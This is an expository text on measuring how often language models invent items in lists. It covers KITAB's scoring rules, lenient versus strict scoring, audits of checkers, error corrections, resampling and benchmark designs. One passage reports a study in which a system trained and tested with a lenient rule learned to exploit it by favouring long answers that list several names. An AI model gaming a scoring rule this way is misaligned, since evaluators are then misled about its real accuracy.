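Some facts remain undecidable even with a better search. In a manual check of 100 facts from GPTKB v1.5, 75 percent were correct and 14 percent incorrect. Most of the rest were undecidable because part of the statement made no sense.

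Different judges can label the same facts differently. In a comparison for GPTKB 2.0, Llama 4 Scout judged facts with fixed search queries, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own. They labeled similar shares true (79.9, 76.2 and 83.9 percent, respectively). But Llama labeled 19.9 percent false and none plausible, while Claude labeled 1.7 percent false and 19.2 percent plausible, and Gemini labeled 1.4 percent false and 11.7 percent plausible. A change in the checking method may therefore explain part of the fall in the false share from 19.5 percent in GPTKB v1.5 to 0.5 percent in GPTKB 2.0.

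## How lenient scoring can overstate performance

Abdin and colleagues expected KITAB's program to mislabel some titles, and they wrote its rules to favour the model in doubtful cases. They acknowledge that the scores may therefore overstate how well the models do, and argue that this makes the poor results "even more interesting". GPT-4, working from memory, answered only 8 percent of the questions with one constraint entirely correctly. If stricter rules could only lower that figure, GPT-4 did badly no matter how many mistakes the program made.

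On this argument, each score is an upper limit, so GPT-4's satisfied fraction of 0.51 would mean that at most about half of the titles in an average answer were correct. That is enough to show that GPT-4 was unreliable, but the true share could be 0.50 or 0.30. Generous rules would also make the irrelevant fraction of 0.26 a lower limit on the share of titles that the author did not write. Anyone who quotes a hallucination rate needs a figure close to the truth, and a lower limit may be far below it. Comparing two models also requires assuming that the generous rules help both about equally.

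Real citations counted as hallucinated make the main hallucination rates in the citation audit too high. A web search found that 8 of 75 citations with low match scores were real. Naser calls the rates conservative because of this result, but a strict threshold raises them, since it accepts fewer citations as real and counts more as hallucinated.

Abdin and colleagues' argument also depends on every rule favouring the model, and some of KITAB's rules work against it.

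### The direction of each rule

The table shows how each feature of KITAB's scoring usually changes the reported scores.

| Feature | Satisfied fraction | Irrelevant fraction | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose title matching | up | down | up |
| Passing a cluster if any of its strings passes | up | no change | no change |
| Accepting word counts off by one | up | no change | either way |
| Crediting alternative titles | up or no change | no change | either way |
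| Merging repeats of a matched book | either way | up | no change |
| Leaving variants of unmatched titles separate | down | up | no change |
| Real books missing from the reference | down | up | either way |

Loose matching can cause an invented title to be scored as correct. Suppose a model must list the books that Toni Morrison published in the 1980s, and it gives the invented title "Beloved Country". The program matches this to *Beloved* and takes the date 1987 from the reference entry. The answer gets a satisfied fraction of 1, an irrelevant fraction of 0, and credit for *Beloved* in the completeness score.

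GPT-4's answer about Johnston McCulley may contain a real case of this. It lists "bold caballero", which counts as McCulley's under KITAB's rules because it contains the title of his book *The Caballero*. Abdin and colleagues also describe it as one of his books. But *The Bold Caballero* is a 1936 film about Zorro, and GPT-4 may have been naming the film.

The tolerance on word counts lets a model pass many questions by chance. For Michael Scott, KITAB accepts 17 titles as having four words, although only six do. A model that ignored the condition and listed all 33 of his recorded books would get a satisfied fraction of 17/33 (0.52), compared with 6/33 (0.18) under an exact rule. Across all the word-count questions, listing every recorded book would give an average of about 0.47. With those books in the prompt, GPT-4 averaged 0.63 and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.43, so GPT-3.5 would have done slightly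 better by copying the whole list.

KITAB also gives credit for alternative titles. If the catalogue has both "Gödel, Escher, Bach" and the full title with its subtitle, "An Eternal Golden Braid", the book is a correct answer whether the question asks for titles ending in "h" or in "d". This helps a model that lists the book under either title. But a model that has learned only the short title may omit the book from the "d" list and get a lower completeness score, even though it applied the condition correctly.

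Merging repeats can raise or lower the satisfied fraction. In the running example, counting every string gives 4/10, because book X appears twice. Merging its two spellings lowers the fraction to 3/9. If the model had instead repeated book P, which is from the wrong decade, merging would have raised the fraction from 3/10 to 3/9. In general, if s of n strings are correct, merging a correct repeat changes the fraction from s/n to (s − 1)/(n − 1), which is lower unless every string is correct. Merging an incorrect repeat changes it to s/(n − 1), which is higher. Whether merging is lenient also depends on the rule it is compared with. In the running example, it is stricter than counting every string but more lenient than ListQA's rule, which gives 3/10.

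Variants of unmatched titles can have a much larger effect. The part of the McCulley answer that Abdin and colleagues print has 15 different titles, 13 of which contain the words "crimson clown". KITAB's rules match the other two and leave the 13 as separate clusters, so the irrelevant fraction is 13/15 (87 percent). If the program also applied its containment check to unmatched titles, it would merge all 13, and the fraction would fall to 1/3. That merge would go too far, because it would combine two real books with the invented ones, but it shows how much one answer's score can depend on a seemingly minor rule.

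### Comparing the running example with the truth

The ten strings in the running example name eight different titles. The table compares the true shares with those from KITAB's rules.

| Measure | Truth | KITAB's rules |
|---|---|---|
| By the novelist and from the 1990s | 4/8 (50%) | 3/9 (33%) |
| By the novelist but from another decade | 2/8 (25%) | 2/9 (22%) |
| Not by the novelist | 2/8 (25%) | 4/9 (44%) |
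| Invented | 1/8 (12.5%) | not measured |
| Share of the novelist's 1990s books that the model named | 4/5 (80%) | 3/4 (75%) |

The rules mostly make the model look worse here, although they are meant to favour it. The exception is the share of books from another decade, which falls slightly because KITAB counts nine clusters instead of eight titles. Part of the gap comes from book S, a correct answer that the reference lacks, and the rest comes from counting the invented title T twice. Reporting the irrelevant fraction as a fabrication rate would give 44 percent, more than three times the true 12.5 percent.

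A small change to the example hides the errors. Suppose the missing book W is called *Harbour* and both variants of T contain that word, as "Harbour Lights" does. The program now matches T to W and labels it satisfied. It therefore counts four satisfied clusters (X, Y, Z and the false match), two unsatisfied ones (P and Q) and two irrelevant ones (R and S). All three fractions equal their true values, but the program has accepted an invented book and rejected a real one. It also reports a completeness of 4/4, although the model never named W.

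Whether these errors make scores too high or too low overall therefore has to be measured. For KITAB, Abdin and colleagues' manual check only partly answers this, because it did not look for false matches. Their conclusion that GPT-4 did badly is safest for the with-context condition, where missing books and invented variants have almost no effect. GPT-4's satisfied fraction in that condition was still only 0.31 on questions about last letters.

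*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of references in scientific papers, shows how to measure errors that make a checker too harsh. The researchers' first search left 4.9 percent of the references unmatched. They reduced this to 1.54 percent by removing text that was not an academic reference and correcting misread titles. Some real references still had no match, so the researchers compared the unmatched rate over time. It was fairly stable through late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. They treat the earlier rate as the checker's error and count only the excess as hallucinated. This gives an estimate for the whole collection but doesn't show which references are invented.

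### One set of answers under three scoring rules

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, measured how much scores and rankings change when only the scoring rule does. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, each with a single correct answer. The prompt supplied the relevant passage, so the questions tested reading and calculation rather than recall. Pall scored the same answers in three ways:

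- The strict rule accepts an answer if it has the same text as the reference, a word-based similarity of at least 72 percent, or the same set of numbers. For yes-or-no questions, it compares the first word.
- Under the judge-only rule, a small language model called phi4-mini decides whether each answer is correct. Yes-or-no questions keep their strict scores.
- The combined rule accepts an answer if either the strict rule or the judge accepts it.

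The strict rule's similarity threshold is lower than KITAB's 80 percent, so it is strict only relative to the other two rules. On average, the models scored 80 percent under the strict rule, 92 percent under the judge-only rule and 97 percent under the combined rule. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 14.5 percentage points to 7.6 and then 3.9. The table shows five models' scores in percent, with their ranks among all twelve models in brackets.

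| Model | Strict | Judge only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7 (1) | 89.7 (9) | 96.6 (5) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7 (3) | 88.7 (10) | 98.0 (1) |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5 (5) | 93.3 (5) | 97.8 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 (10) | 94.8 (1) | 96.6 (5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1 (12) | 92.4 (7) | 98.0 (1) |

Only Kimi K2 had the same rank under the strict and judge-only rules. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, which is not significantly different from zero with twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the same score but fell from first to ninth because the judge raised most of the other models' scores above it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill went from last place to a tie for first under the combined rule, because the judge could review 99 of the answers that the strict rule had rejected and accepted 93 of them.

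Some of those 93 were probably wrong. Pall checked 14 of DeepSeek's rejected answers on which phi4-mini and another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed. Phi4-mini had accepted ten, and Pall considered seven of those incorrect. These were disputed cases, so that share doesn't apply to all 93. The combined rule keeps every such mistake, though, because the judge can never reject an answer. In an earlier trial with Gemini as the judge, Pall found three errors among 28 verdicts, all on calculations with sound intermediate steps but a wrong final result.

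A judge model told to be more lenient may still give lower scores. Pall used phi4-mini as the judge, with instructions to require exact numbers, to allow a rounding difference of 0.1 percent, or to allow 1 percent. Eleven of the twelve models scored lower with the 1 percent tolerance than with exact numbers, although a looser tolerance should never lower a score. LLaMA-3.3-70B fell from 94.3 to 88.7 percent. The judge evidently did not apply its instructions consistently, and changing one phrase affected verdicts that had nothing to do with rounding.

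Pall's figures don't apply to KITAB, whose questions have many answers and test recall. A list scorer also has to pair items and handle repeats, so it can make more kinds of error. But Pall's study does show that leniency can help some models far more than others, so it may change their ranking.

### When a system learns to exploit a lenient rule

The difference grows if developers train a system with the same lenient rule that they use to test it. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) built a system that chooses among several candidate answers to a question. They first trained and tested it with a rule that counted an answer as correct if it contained the correct name anywhere. The system learned to favor long answers that listed several names. Under a strict rule, its score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while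 the scores of competing methods changed by a few points. The lenient rule had accepted 435 answers longer than six words from this system, compared with 32 from a simple baseline.

Pham Van and Tran also found a scoring rule that understated a model's performance. Their scorer kept only the text before the first vertical bar, but Llama 3.1 8B often wrote the subject of the question first and the answer after the bar. Its baseline score was 14.0 under that rule and 27.5 when the scorer used the whole answer.

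Containment can also count an answer as correct when it mentions the reference answer only to reject it. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models answer questions in conversation, gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which a program searching for "Edward Hopper" would mark correct. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in models that process images and text, warns of a similar problem when a model's written reasoning happens to mention the reference answer. For KITAB answers, the scoring program avoids most of these errors by extracting the titles from the final list before matching them.

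### Scoring the same lists strictly and leniently

An evaluator can find out how much a list benchmark depends on its rules without running the models again:

1. Save the raw answers and apply every rule to the same text. New answers would mix changes in the model's output with changes in the scoring.
2. Write a strict and a lenient version of each rule. Strict matching could require identical text after removing capitals and punctuation, or a recorded alternative title, while lenient matching could use KITAB's checks. Word counts could be exact or off by one.
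3. Credit each reference item only once. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to list whole sets of facts, does this by accepting exact matches first, asking a language model about the rest, and then pairing each item with at most one reference item.
4. Change one rule at a time to see which one moves the score, then change them all together. Report both results for every model and check whether the ranking holds.
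5. Read the items on which the versions disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree. Pall read 174 disputed answers and 64 others. Even in the second group, Pall agreed with the automatic verdict only 89.1 percent of the time.
6. Run titles with known labels through the matching program. Real books by the author from another catalogue show how often it rejects correct titles, and deliberately invented titles show how often it accepts false ones.

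Some rules are stricter in one respect and more lenient in another. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report a "relaxed" recall for ListQA, which searches the whole response for the text of each reference item. Unlike their main score, it can count a correct item that a model put in a sentence after the list. But it doesn't match "NE Patriots" to "New England Patriots", as the main score does. Evaluators should therefore say which rule they changed instead of calling a whole method strict or lenient.

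The true figure can also lie outside the range between the strict and lenient results. In the running example, the satisfied fraction ranges from 30 to 40 percent, depending on how the evaluator treats repeats. The true figure is 50 percent, and every version is too low because the reference list lacks book S.

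## Estimating the fabricated share when some items stay unresolved

Suppose a checker looks up 1,000 items from a model's lists and labels 700 of them existing, 180 fabricated and 120 unresolved. If every label is correct, the model invented at least 180 items. If it also invented all the unresolved ones, the total is 300. The fabricated share therefore lies between 18 and 30 percent:

- lower bound = fabricated / all items
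- upper bound = (fabricated + unresolved) / all items

Collecting more items does not narrow this range if the labels keep the same proportions.

Evaluators often report a single figure instead, which requires an assumption about the 120 unresolved items. Counting them all as fabricated gives 30 percent and assumes that the search never fails to confirm a real item. Dropping them gives 180/880, or 20.5 percent, and assumes that unresolved items are fabricated at the same rate as resolved ones.

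Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced the same problem with people who had not taken a test. They could not treat the tested people as a random sample, because the authorities mostly tested people with symptoms. Illinois had tested about 0.5 percent of its population by April 6, 2020, so the results alone barely narrowed the possible infection rate. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested people and allowed for some false negatives. Their range for the Illinois infection rate was still 0.1 to 51.7 percent.

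A similar assumption for lists is that the fabricated share is at least as high among unresolved items as among resolved ones. This would raise the lower bound in the example from 18 to 20.5 percent. The assumption is plausible for citations, but it would probably have been wrong for the "unknown" web addresses that Rao and colleagues opened, because most of them led to live pages or to sites that blocked access.

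### Auditing a sample of each label

Checking a random sample of the unresolved items by hand gives a better estimate. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of the 120 and finds that 30 are fabricated. Applying that 60 percent to all 120 adds 72 items to the 180 already labelled fabricated, for a total of 252, or 25.2 percent of all items.

The other two labels can also be wrong, so the auditor should sample items with those labels too. The table adds audits of 100 items labeled "existing" and 50 labeled "fabricated".

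| Label | Items | Audited | Fabricated in the audit | Estimated fabricated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 700 | 100 | 3 (3%) | 21 |
| Fabricated | 180 | 50 | 44 (88%) | 158.4 |
| Unresolved | 120 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | | 251.4 |

The estimate is still about 25 percent because the two kinds of label error almost cancel. The checker accepted about 21 fabricated items as real and labelled about 21.6 real items as fabricated.

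For the general formula, let w be the share of all items with a given label, n the number of those items that the auditor checked, and f the share of the checked items that are fabricated. Then, adding over the labels:

- estimated fabricated share = sum of w × f
- standard error = √(sum of w² × f × (1 − f) / n)

In the example, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 22 to 28 percent. Half of the variance comes from the "existing" label. Its error rate is only 3 percent, but it covers 700 items, so a small mistake in that rate has a real effect on the overall estimate. An evaluator who used all 200 checks on the doubtful items would not measure that error rate. The split of 100, 50 and 50 is close to the best possible for these numbers.

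The formula reduces the main estimate in Naser's citation audit, the fabricated share, from 41.7 to 16.8 percent. It weights the web search's results by the size of each group (58.3 percent confirmed matches, 24.3 percent probable matches and 17.4 percent with lower scores). The lower estimate may still include real works that the search could not find.

The standard error formula understates the uncertainty in the confirmed group, where it gives zero because the audit found no errors. With no errors in 75 audited items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. Because the group is so large, a rate that high would add 2.3 percentage points to the total.

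An audit can also leave items unresolved. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the fabricated share for Claude Sonnet's baseline citations could be anywhere from 15.7 to 61.9 percent based on the labels alone. Applying the results of their manual check to all three labels narrows this to about 35 to 57 percent. The range is still wide mainly because people couldn't settle many of the unresolved citations either. It is also rough, since the checked citations came from all four models, not just Claude Sonnet.

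### When the truth lies outside the bounds

The bounds of 18 and 30 percent hold only if the "existing" and "fabricated" labels are correct. If 20 percent of the "existing" items in the example were fabricated instead of 3 percent, the total would be 140 + 158.4 + 72 = 370.4, or 37 percent, which is above the upper bound. The true share can also be below the lower bound. It would be 10.2 percent if half of the "fabricated" labels were wrong, all the "existing" labels were right, and only 10 percent of the unresolved items were fabricated.

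*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) gives bounds that allow for labeling errors. To compute them, an evaluator needs a minimum accuracy for each label. If at least 88 percent of the "fabricated" labels are right, the lower bound is 0.88 × 18, or 15.8 percent. If at least 97 percent of the "existing" labels are right, the upper bound is 100 − 0.97 × 70, or 32.1 percent.

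Chen and colleagues prove that without any information about accuracy, the true share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Asking several language models to label each item does not solve this by itself, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

In January 2026, İlter reported that a program could not trace 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models. İlter called this a lower bound because some citations of unknown status were probably untraceable too. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects that bound, which was far too high. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. Counting the four unresolved references as fabricated raises this to only 0.19 percent.

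The original program had read the citations from PDF text. Where the space after a DOI was missing, it joined the DOI to the words that followed, and the lookup failed. Of the 939 citations it had flagged, 652 referred to real works, and 208 matched no reference in the source files and were probably fragments of tables or captions. None of the 939 was among the 13 fabricated references.

### An audit of a checker for cardiology answers

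In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited both the claims that an automatic checker rejected and a sample of those it accepted. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared each claim in the answers with passages from the guidelines. The researchers ran this three times with each of four ways of retrieving passages.

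They read all 606 claims that the checker refuted on its first pass, and a physician confirmed the ones they considered hallucinations:

| What the audit found | Refuted claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows another version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

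Counting every refuted claim as a hallucination would have roughly doubled the number detected. A second check with GPT-5.4 helped only partly, because it agreed with the checker's refutation of 82 percent of the true hallucinations but also of 113 of the 235 correct claims.

To look for missed errors, Masimov and colleagues took 300 claims that the checker had accepted. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of them. The physician then reviewed all 11, along with 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the disputed claims and two of the others were wrong. The miss rate has to weight each group by its share of the 300 claims:

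(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) = 1.0% + 2.2% = 3.2%

Pooling the reviewed claims gives a miss rate of 5/100, or 5 percent, which is too high because disputed claims were wrong much more often and are over-represented in the review. Masimov and colleagues write that pooling would overstate the miss rate roughly threefold, but their figures give a factor of 1.6. The review over-represents disputed claims by a factor of three, since they make up 11 percent of the reviewed claims but 3.7 percent of the 300.

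The checker accepted 14,274 claims, and Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 452 of them (3.2 percent) were wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 95 to 963. The checker may have missed more errors than the 284 it caught. If the accepted and refuted claims together are all the claims it checked, it refuted 4.1 percent of them, while about 4.9 percent were wrong. The two rates are close only because the checker also refuted some correct claims, which offset many of the errors it missed.

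### Correcting a rate for known errors

An evaluator who already knows how often a checker errs can correct its results without auditing every new set of lists. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, derived the correction for medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. It uses two properties of the checker. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated items that it flags, and specificity is the share of real items that it does not flag. The flagged share combines correct flags and false alarms:

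flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example of 1,000 items, the checker labelled 180 fabricated. According to the audit, it caught 158.4 of the 251.4 fabricated items (a sensitivity of 63.0 percent) and left 97.1 percent of the real ones unflagged. The formula gives (0.180 + 0.971 − 1) / (0.630 + 0.971 − 1), or about 25 percent, the same result as before.

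The formula has no answer if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the checker then flags real and fabricated items equally often. If the sum is only slightly above 1, a small error in either one changes the result greatly. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows that the corrected estimate can be very uncertain even with a good test. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3 percent) were positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

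The corrected estimate can even be negative. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models for lists of ten recommendations and used an automatic checker to see whether each item was in a catalogue of films, toys or local businesses. One person labelled 201 items by hand to measure the checker's errors. Only three of the labelled films were missing from the film catalogue, too few to estimate how well the checker recognised such films. For three of the four models, the corrected share of missing films was below zero.

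Error rates measured on one set of items may also be wrong for another. In the real-world set compiled by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 flagged about 52 percent of all references. Correcting that figure with the model's error rates on their generated set gives an estimate of 57 percent, but only 14 percent of the references were false.

Comparing models is riskier still, because a checker may make more errors on one model's items than on another's. Suppose model A fabricates 10 percent of its citations and model B fabricates 15 percent. The checker catches 90 percent of the fabrications from both, but it wrongly flags 20 percent of A's real citations and only 5 percent of B's, because A cites lesser-known works. It then flags 27 percent of A's citations and about 18 percent of B's. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on B gives 26 percent for A and 15 percent for B, so A still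 looks worse even though it fabricates less. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data on biology questions and recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model.

### Resampling whole questions

The standard errors above treat every item as independent, but items in the same answer often go wrong together. Once GPT-4 started listing Crimson Clown titles for Johnston McCulley, one invented title led to another. A hundred invented titles from one such answer are much weaker evidence about a model than a hundred from different answers.

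*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual measure of this loss, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of items per answer, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same answer. If the 1,000 items came from 100 lists of ten and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. The sample would then carry only as much information as about 270 independent items, and the standard error would almost double. The loss can be large in practice. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery by chatbots, 8,830 responses to 350 prompts carried only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

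The standard remedy, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), is to resample whole questions:

1. Draw questions at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every item in the answers to the chosen questions, with its label and any audit result.
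3. Calculate the fabricated share again, including the audit correction.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the interval.

To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same sample of questions for both, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other.

Zhao and colleagues resampled their 144 questions in this way. For Claude Sonnet with the baseline prompt, the interval for the share of citations that existed was 33.5 to 42.6 percent. Treating the 720 citations as independent would have given about 34.6 to 41.6 percent.

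The difference can be much larger for rare errors. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references İlter found were in two papers, one of which contained seven. İlter's interval of 0.08 to 0.25 percent treats the references as independent. If İlter had resampled the 50 papers instead, about 36 percent of the samples would have left out the paper with seven fabrications. Resampling also needs a reasonable number of questions, since it cannot show how a model would do on kinds of question missing from the benchmark. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals are unreliable for small benchmarks, including those with grouped questions.

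### Averaging per question or pooling items

Evaluators can average the fabricated share over questions, as KITAB does with its fractions, or pool all the items. Suppose a model answers one question with 5 titles, 4 of them fabricated, and another with 20 titles, 2 of them fabricated. The shares are 80 and 10 percent, so their average is 45 percent. Pooling gives 6 fabricated titles out of 25, or 24 percent.

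Both figures are correct. The pooled share is the probability that a title picked at random from all the lists is fabricated, which matters to someone who checks titles one by one. The per-question average is the share a user can expect in the answer to a randomly chosen question. Pooling gives a lower figure here because the longer list is more accurate, and would give a higher one if longer lists had a larger share of fabricated titles.

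Empty answers affect only the per-question average. If the model returned nothing for a third question and the evaluator counted that as 0 percent fabricated, the average would fall from 45 to 30 percent, while the pooled share would stay at 24 percent. In İlter's first audit, the program extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and the stored data gave each of them a rate of zero, even though those papers contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

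Pooling citations across models gives more weight to models that write longer lists. Naser's overall rate of 41.7 percent pools citations from ten models, with 8,471 from DeepSeek V3.1 and 3,555 from GPT-5-mini. Giving each model the same weight lowers the rate to 39.3 percent. The cardiology results also depend on whether repeated claims are counted. Only 160 of the 606 refuted claims are distinct, and the rest are repeats from different runs and retrieval methods. True hallucinations make up 37 percent of the distinct claims (59 of 160) but 47 percent of all 606, because the checker refuted each true hallucination more times, on average, than each of the other claims.

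## Questions built so that every item can be checked

Auditing unresolved items takes time, and some stay unresolved even after a person has searched for them. Benchmark designers can avoid most of this work by asking only about subjects with a known and complete record. They have tried historical lists, simulated documents and invented names. These designs make errors easier to prove, but their questions differ from open requests such as "list this novelist's books", so their error rates may not apply to those requests.

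### Historical lists with fixed dates

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran based ListQA's 9,045 questions on 3,765 Wikipedia tables about subjects such as sport, films and politics. Many questions include dates so that the answers won't change. The answer to "What are the Flying Star Cafe locations?" changes whenever a branch opens or closes, so the question writers would ask which branches opened from 2000 to 2024. They also left out matters of opinion, such as the best vegan restaurants in New York. Reference answers average 4.7 items.

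If the table is complete, an item without a match is a wrong answer to the question, and nobody has to search for it. But a missing match does not establish whether the item exists, as the case of *Wonderlus* showed. In the running example, a complete reference list would contain book S and so remove that error, but it would not distinguish R, a real book by another writer, from T, an invented title.

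Completeness is also hard to guarantee. The source table may lack a correct item, and copying from it also led to omissions. Reviewers flagged missing items in 532 draft questions.

The table shows some of the scores that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report. They are average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | From memory | From memory, with extended reasoning | With the source page |
|---|---|---|---|
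| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not available | 60.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 36.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 18.7 | 80.5 |

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, raised scores by 2.7 to 9.2 points for all eight models tested with and without it. The small gain for Claude Opus 4.6 may partly reflect a limit of 2,048 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, but it can't run without reasoning, so we can't tell how much reasoning contributed. Newer models from the same developers are now available, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

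When Claude Opus 4.6 had the source page in its prompt, its score rose by 50 points. Most of its errors from memory were therefore failures of recall, not of selecting or formatting items, much as in KITAB's with-context condition. The page also moved Gemma 4 31B from 11 points behind GPT-5.4 mini to almost 5 points ahead. Comparing scores with and without the page may slightly exaggerate the failure of recall, because the page contains the table that the reference answer is based on. A model that answers from memory can lose credit for a correct item missing from the table, which can't happen to a model that copies the table.

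Omissions and badly formatted items lower F1, as invented items do, so the scores aren't hallucination rates. GPT-5.4's score of 36.5, for example, doesn't mean that it invented the other 63.5 percent.

They also don't show whether a model would do better or worse on open lists. The prompt specifies that every answer has 3 to 10 items, and the benchmark gives no credit for declining to answer, which encourages a model that can recall only two winners to guess a third. Often only three or four items are correct, whereas if a user asks for five papers on a popular topic, hundreds may qualify and the model can list the ones it recalls best, which would make open lists easier. But every ListQA subject has a Wikipedia table, and 78 percent of the questions concern the United States, so a model could easily do worse on the books of a little-known novelist from elsewhere.

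### Simulated documents

An evaluator who invents the facts knows exactly what does not exist. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, uses this approach in a benchmark called RIKER:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and leases.
2. It uses templates to turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear across the documents, as they would in a real company.
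3. It generates questions and takes the correct answers from the database.
4. The model receives all the documents in its prompt, and the program compares its answers with the database.

Some questions have no answer because they ask about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, or about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause. The model should reply that the information is unknown or not applicable, and any specific answer is a fabrication.

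Roig reports two rates. Grounding is the share of correct answers to questions that a single document can answer. Fabrication is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model invented an answer. Neither is enough alone, because a model that replied "unknown" to everything would never fabricate but would also be useless. The table shows both rates as percentages for six of the ten models in a study that used equal numbers of the two types of question.

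| Model | Grounding | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.7 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4 | 45.0 |
| Granite-4-Small | 67.5 | 54.5 |

In Roig's study of ten models, those with higher grounding tended to fabricate less, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 between high grounding and low fabrication. This contradicts Roig's conclusion that grounding does not predict resistance to fabrication. But models with similar grounding can still fabricate at very different rates. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 differ by less than two points in grounding, yet DeepSeek fabricated eight times as often.

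The amount of text in the prompt also matters. In Roig's main experiment, GLM-4.6 fabricated answers to 10.2 percent of the unanswerable questions with about 32,000 tokens of documents and 78.6 percent with 200,000. Roig says that the study in the table used 128,000 tokens, but the reported totals come to about 27,500 per question, which fits the 32,000-token collection. The discrepancy affects how to read the figure of 38.8 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, because the model's rate in the main experiment was 39.8 percent with 32,000 tokens and 53.3 percent with 128,000.

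RIKER also has questions that ask for lists, such as all the tenants of one landlord. The database could be used to classify each wrong name in such a list as misattributed if it belongs to another landlord's tenant, or fabricated if it appears nowhere in the database. Roig doesn't report this breakdown. Roig excludes list questions from the hallucination rates because a wrong answer may also result from a missed document or a miscalculation, and suggests hallucination tests with lists as future work.

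The published rates therefore don't apply to lists written from memory, or even to all lists drawn from supplied documents. When KITAB's prompts included an author's books, GPT-4 added almost no titles from outside the list, but most of those questions had correct answers in the prompt. RIKER's fabrication rate covers only unanswerable questions, which ask about something that isn't in the documents, so it doesn't measure how often a model adds an invented item to a list of real ones.

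### Invented names

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests what models say from memory about things that do not exist. It uses 62,411 invented names, made from parts of real ones. To create a technical term, a program replaces half the words of a real term with other words or blends of words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". For the name of an event or a creative work, the program combines a common pattern with more distinctive words, as in "Battle for Wagner".

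The program then searches for each name in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and keeps only names without an exact match. It rejected 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. Of the rejected names, 3,402 appeared only once in Dolma, so a smaller collection would probably have lacked some of them, and a larger one would probably contain some of the names the program kept.

Jung and Gonen checked 2,260 of the names in two other ways. A model with web search flagged 4.6 percent as existing. A second check found variants of 6.9 percent in Dolma, such as different spellings, although some variants meant something else. Removing either group barely changed the results. This method has the same weakness as searching for a model's citations, because no index is complete. But a benchmark designer can discard a doubtful name before asking about it, while an evaluator has to label every item that a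 model lists.

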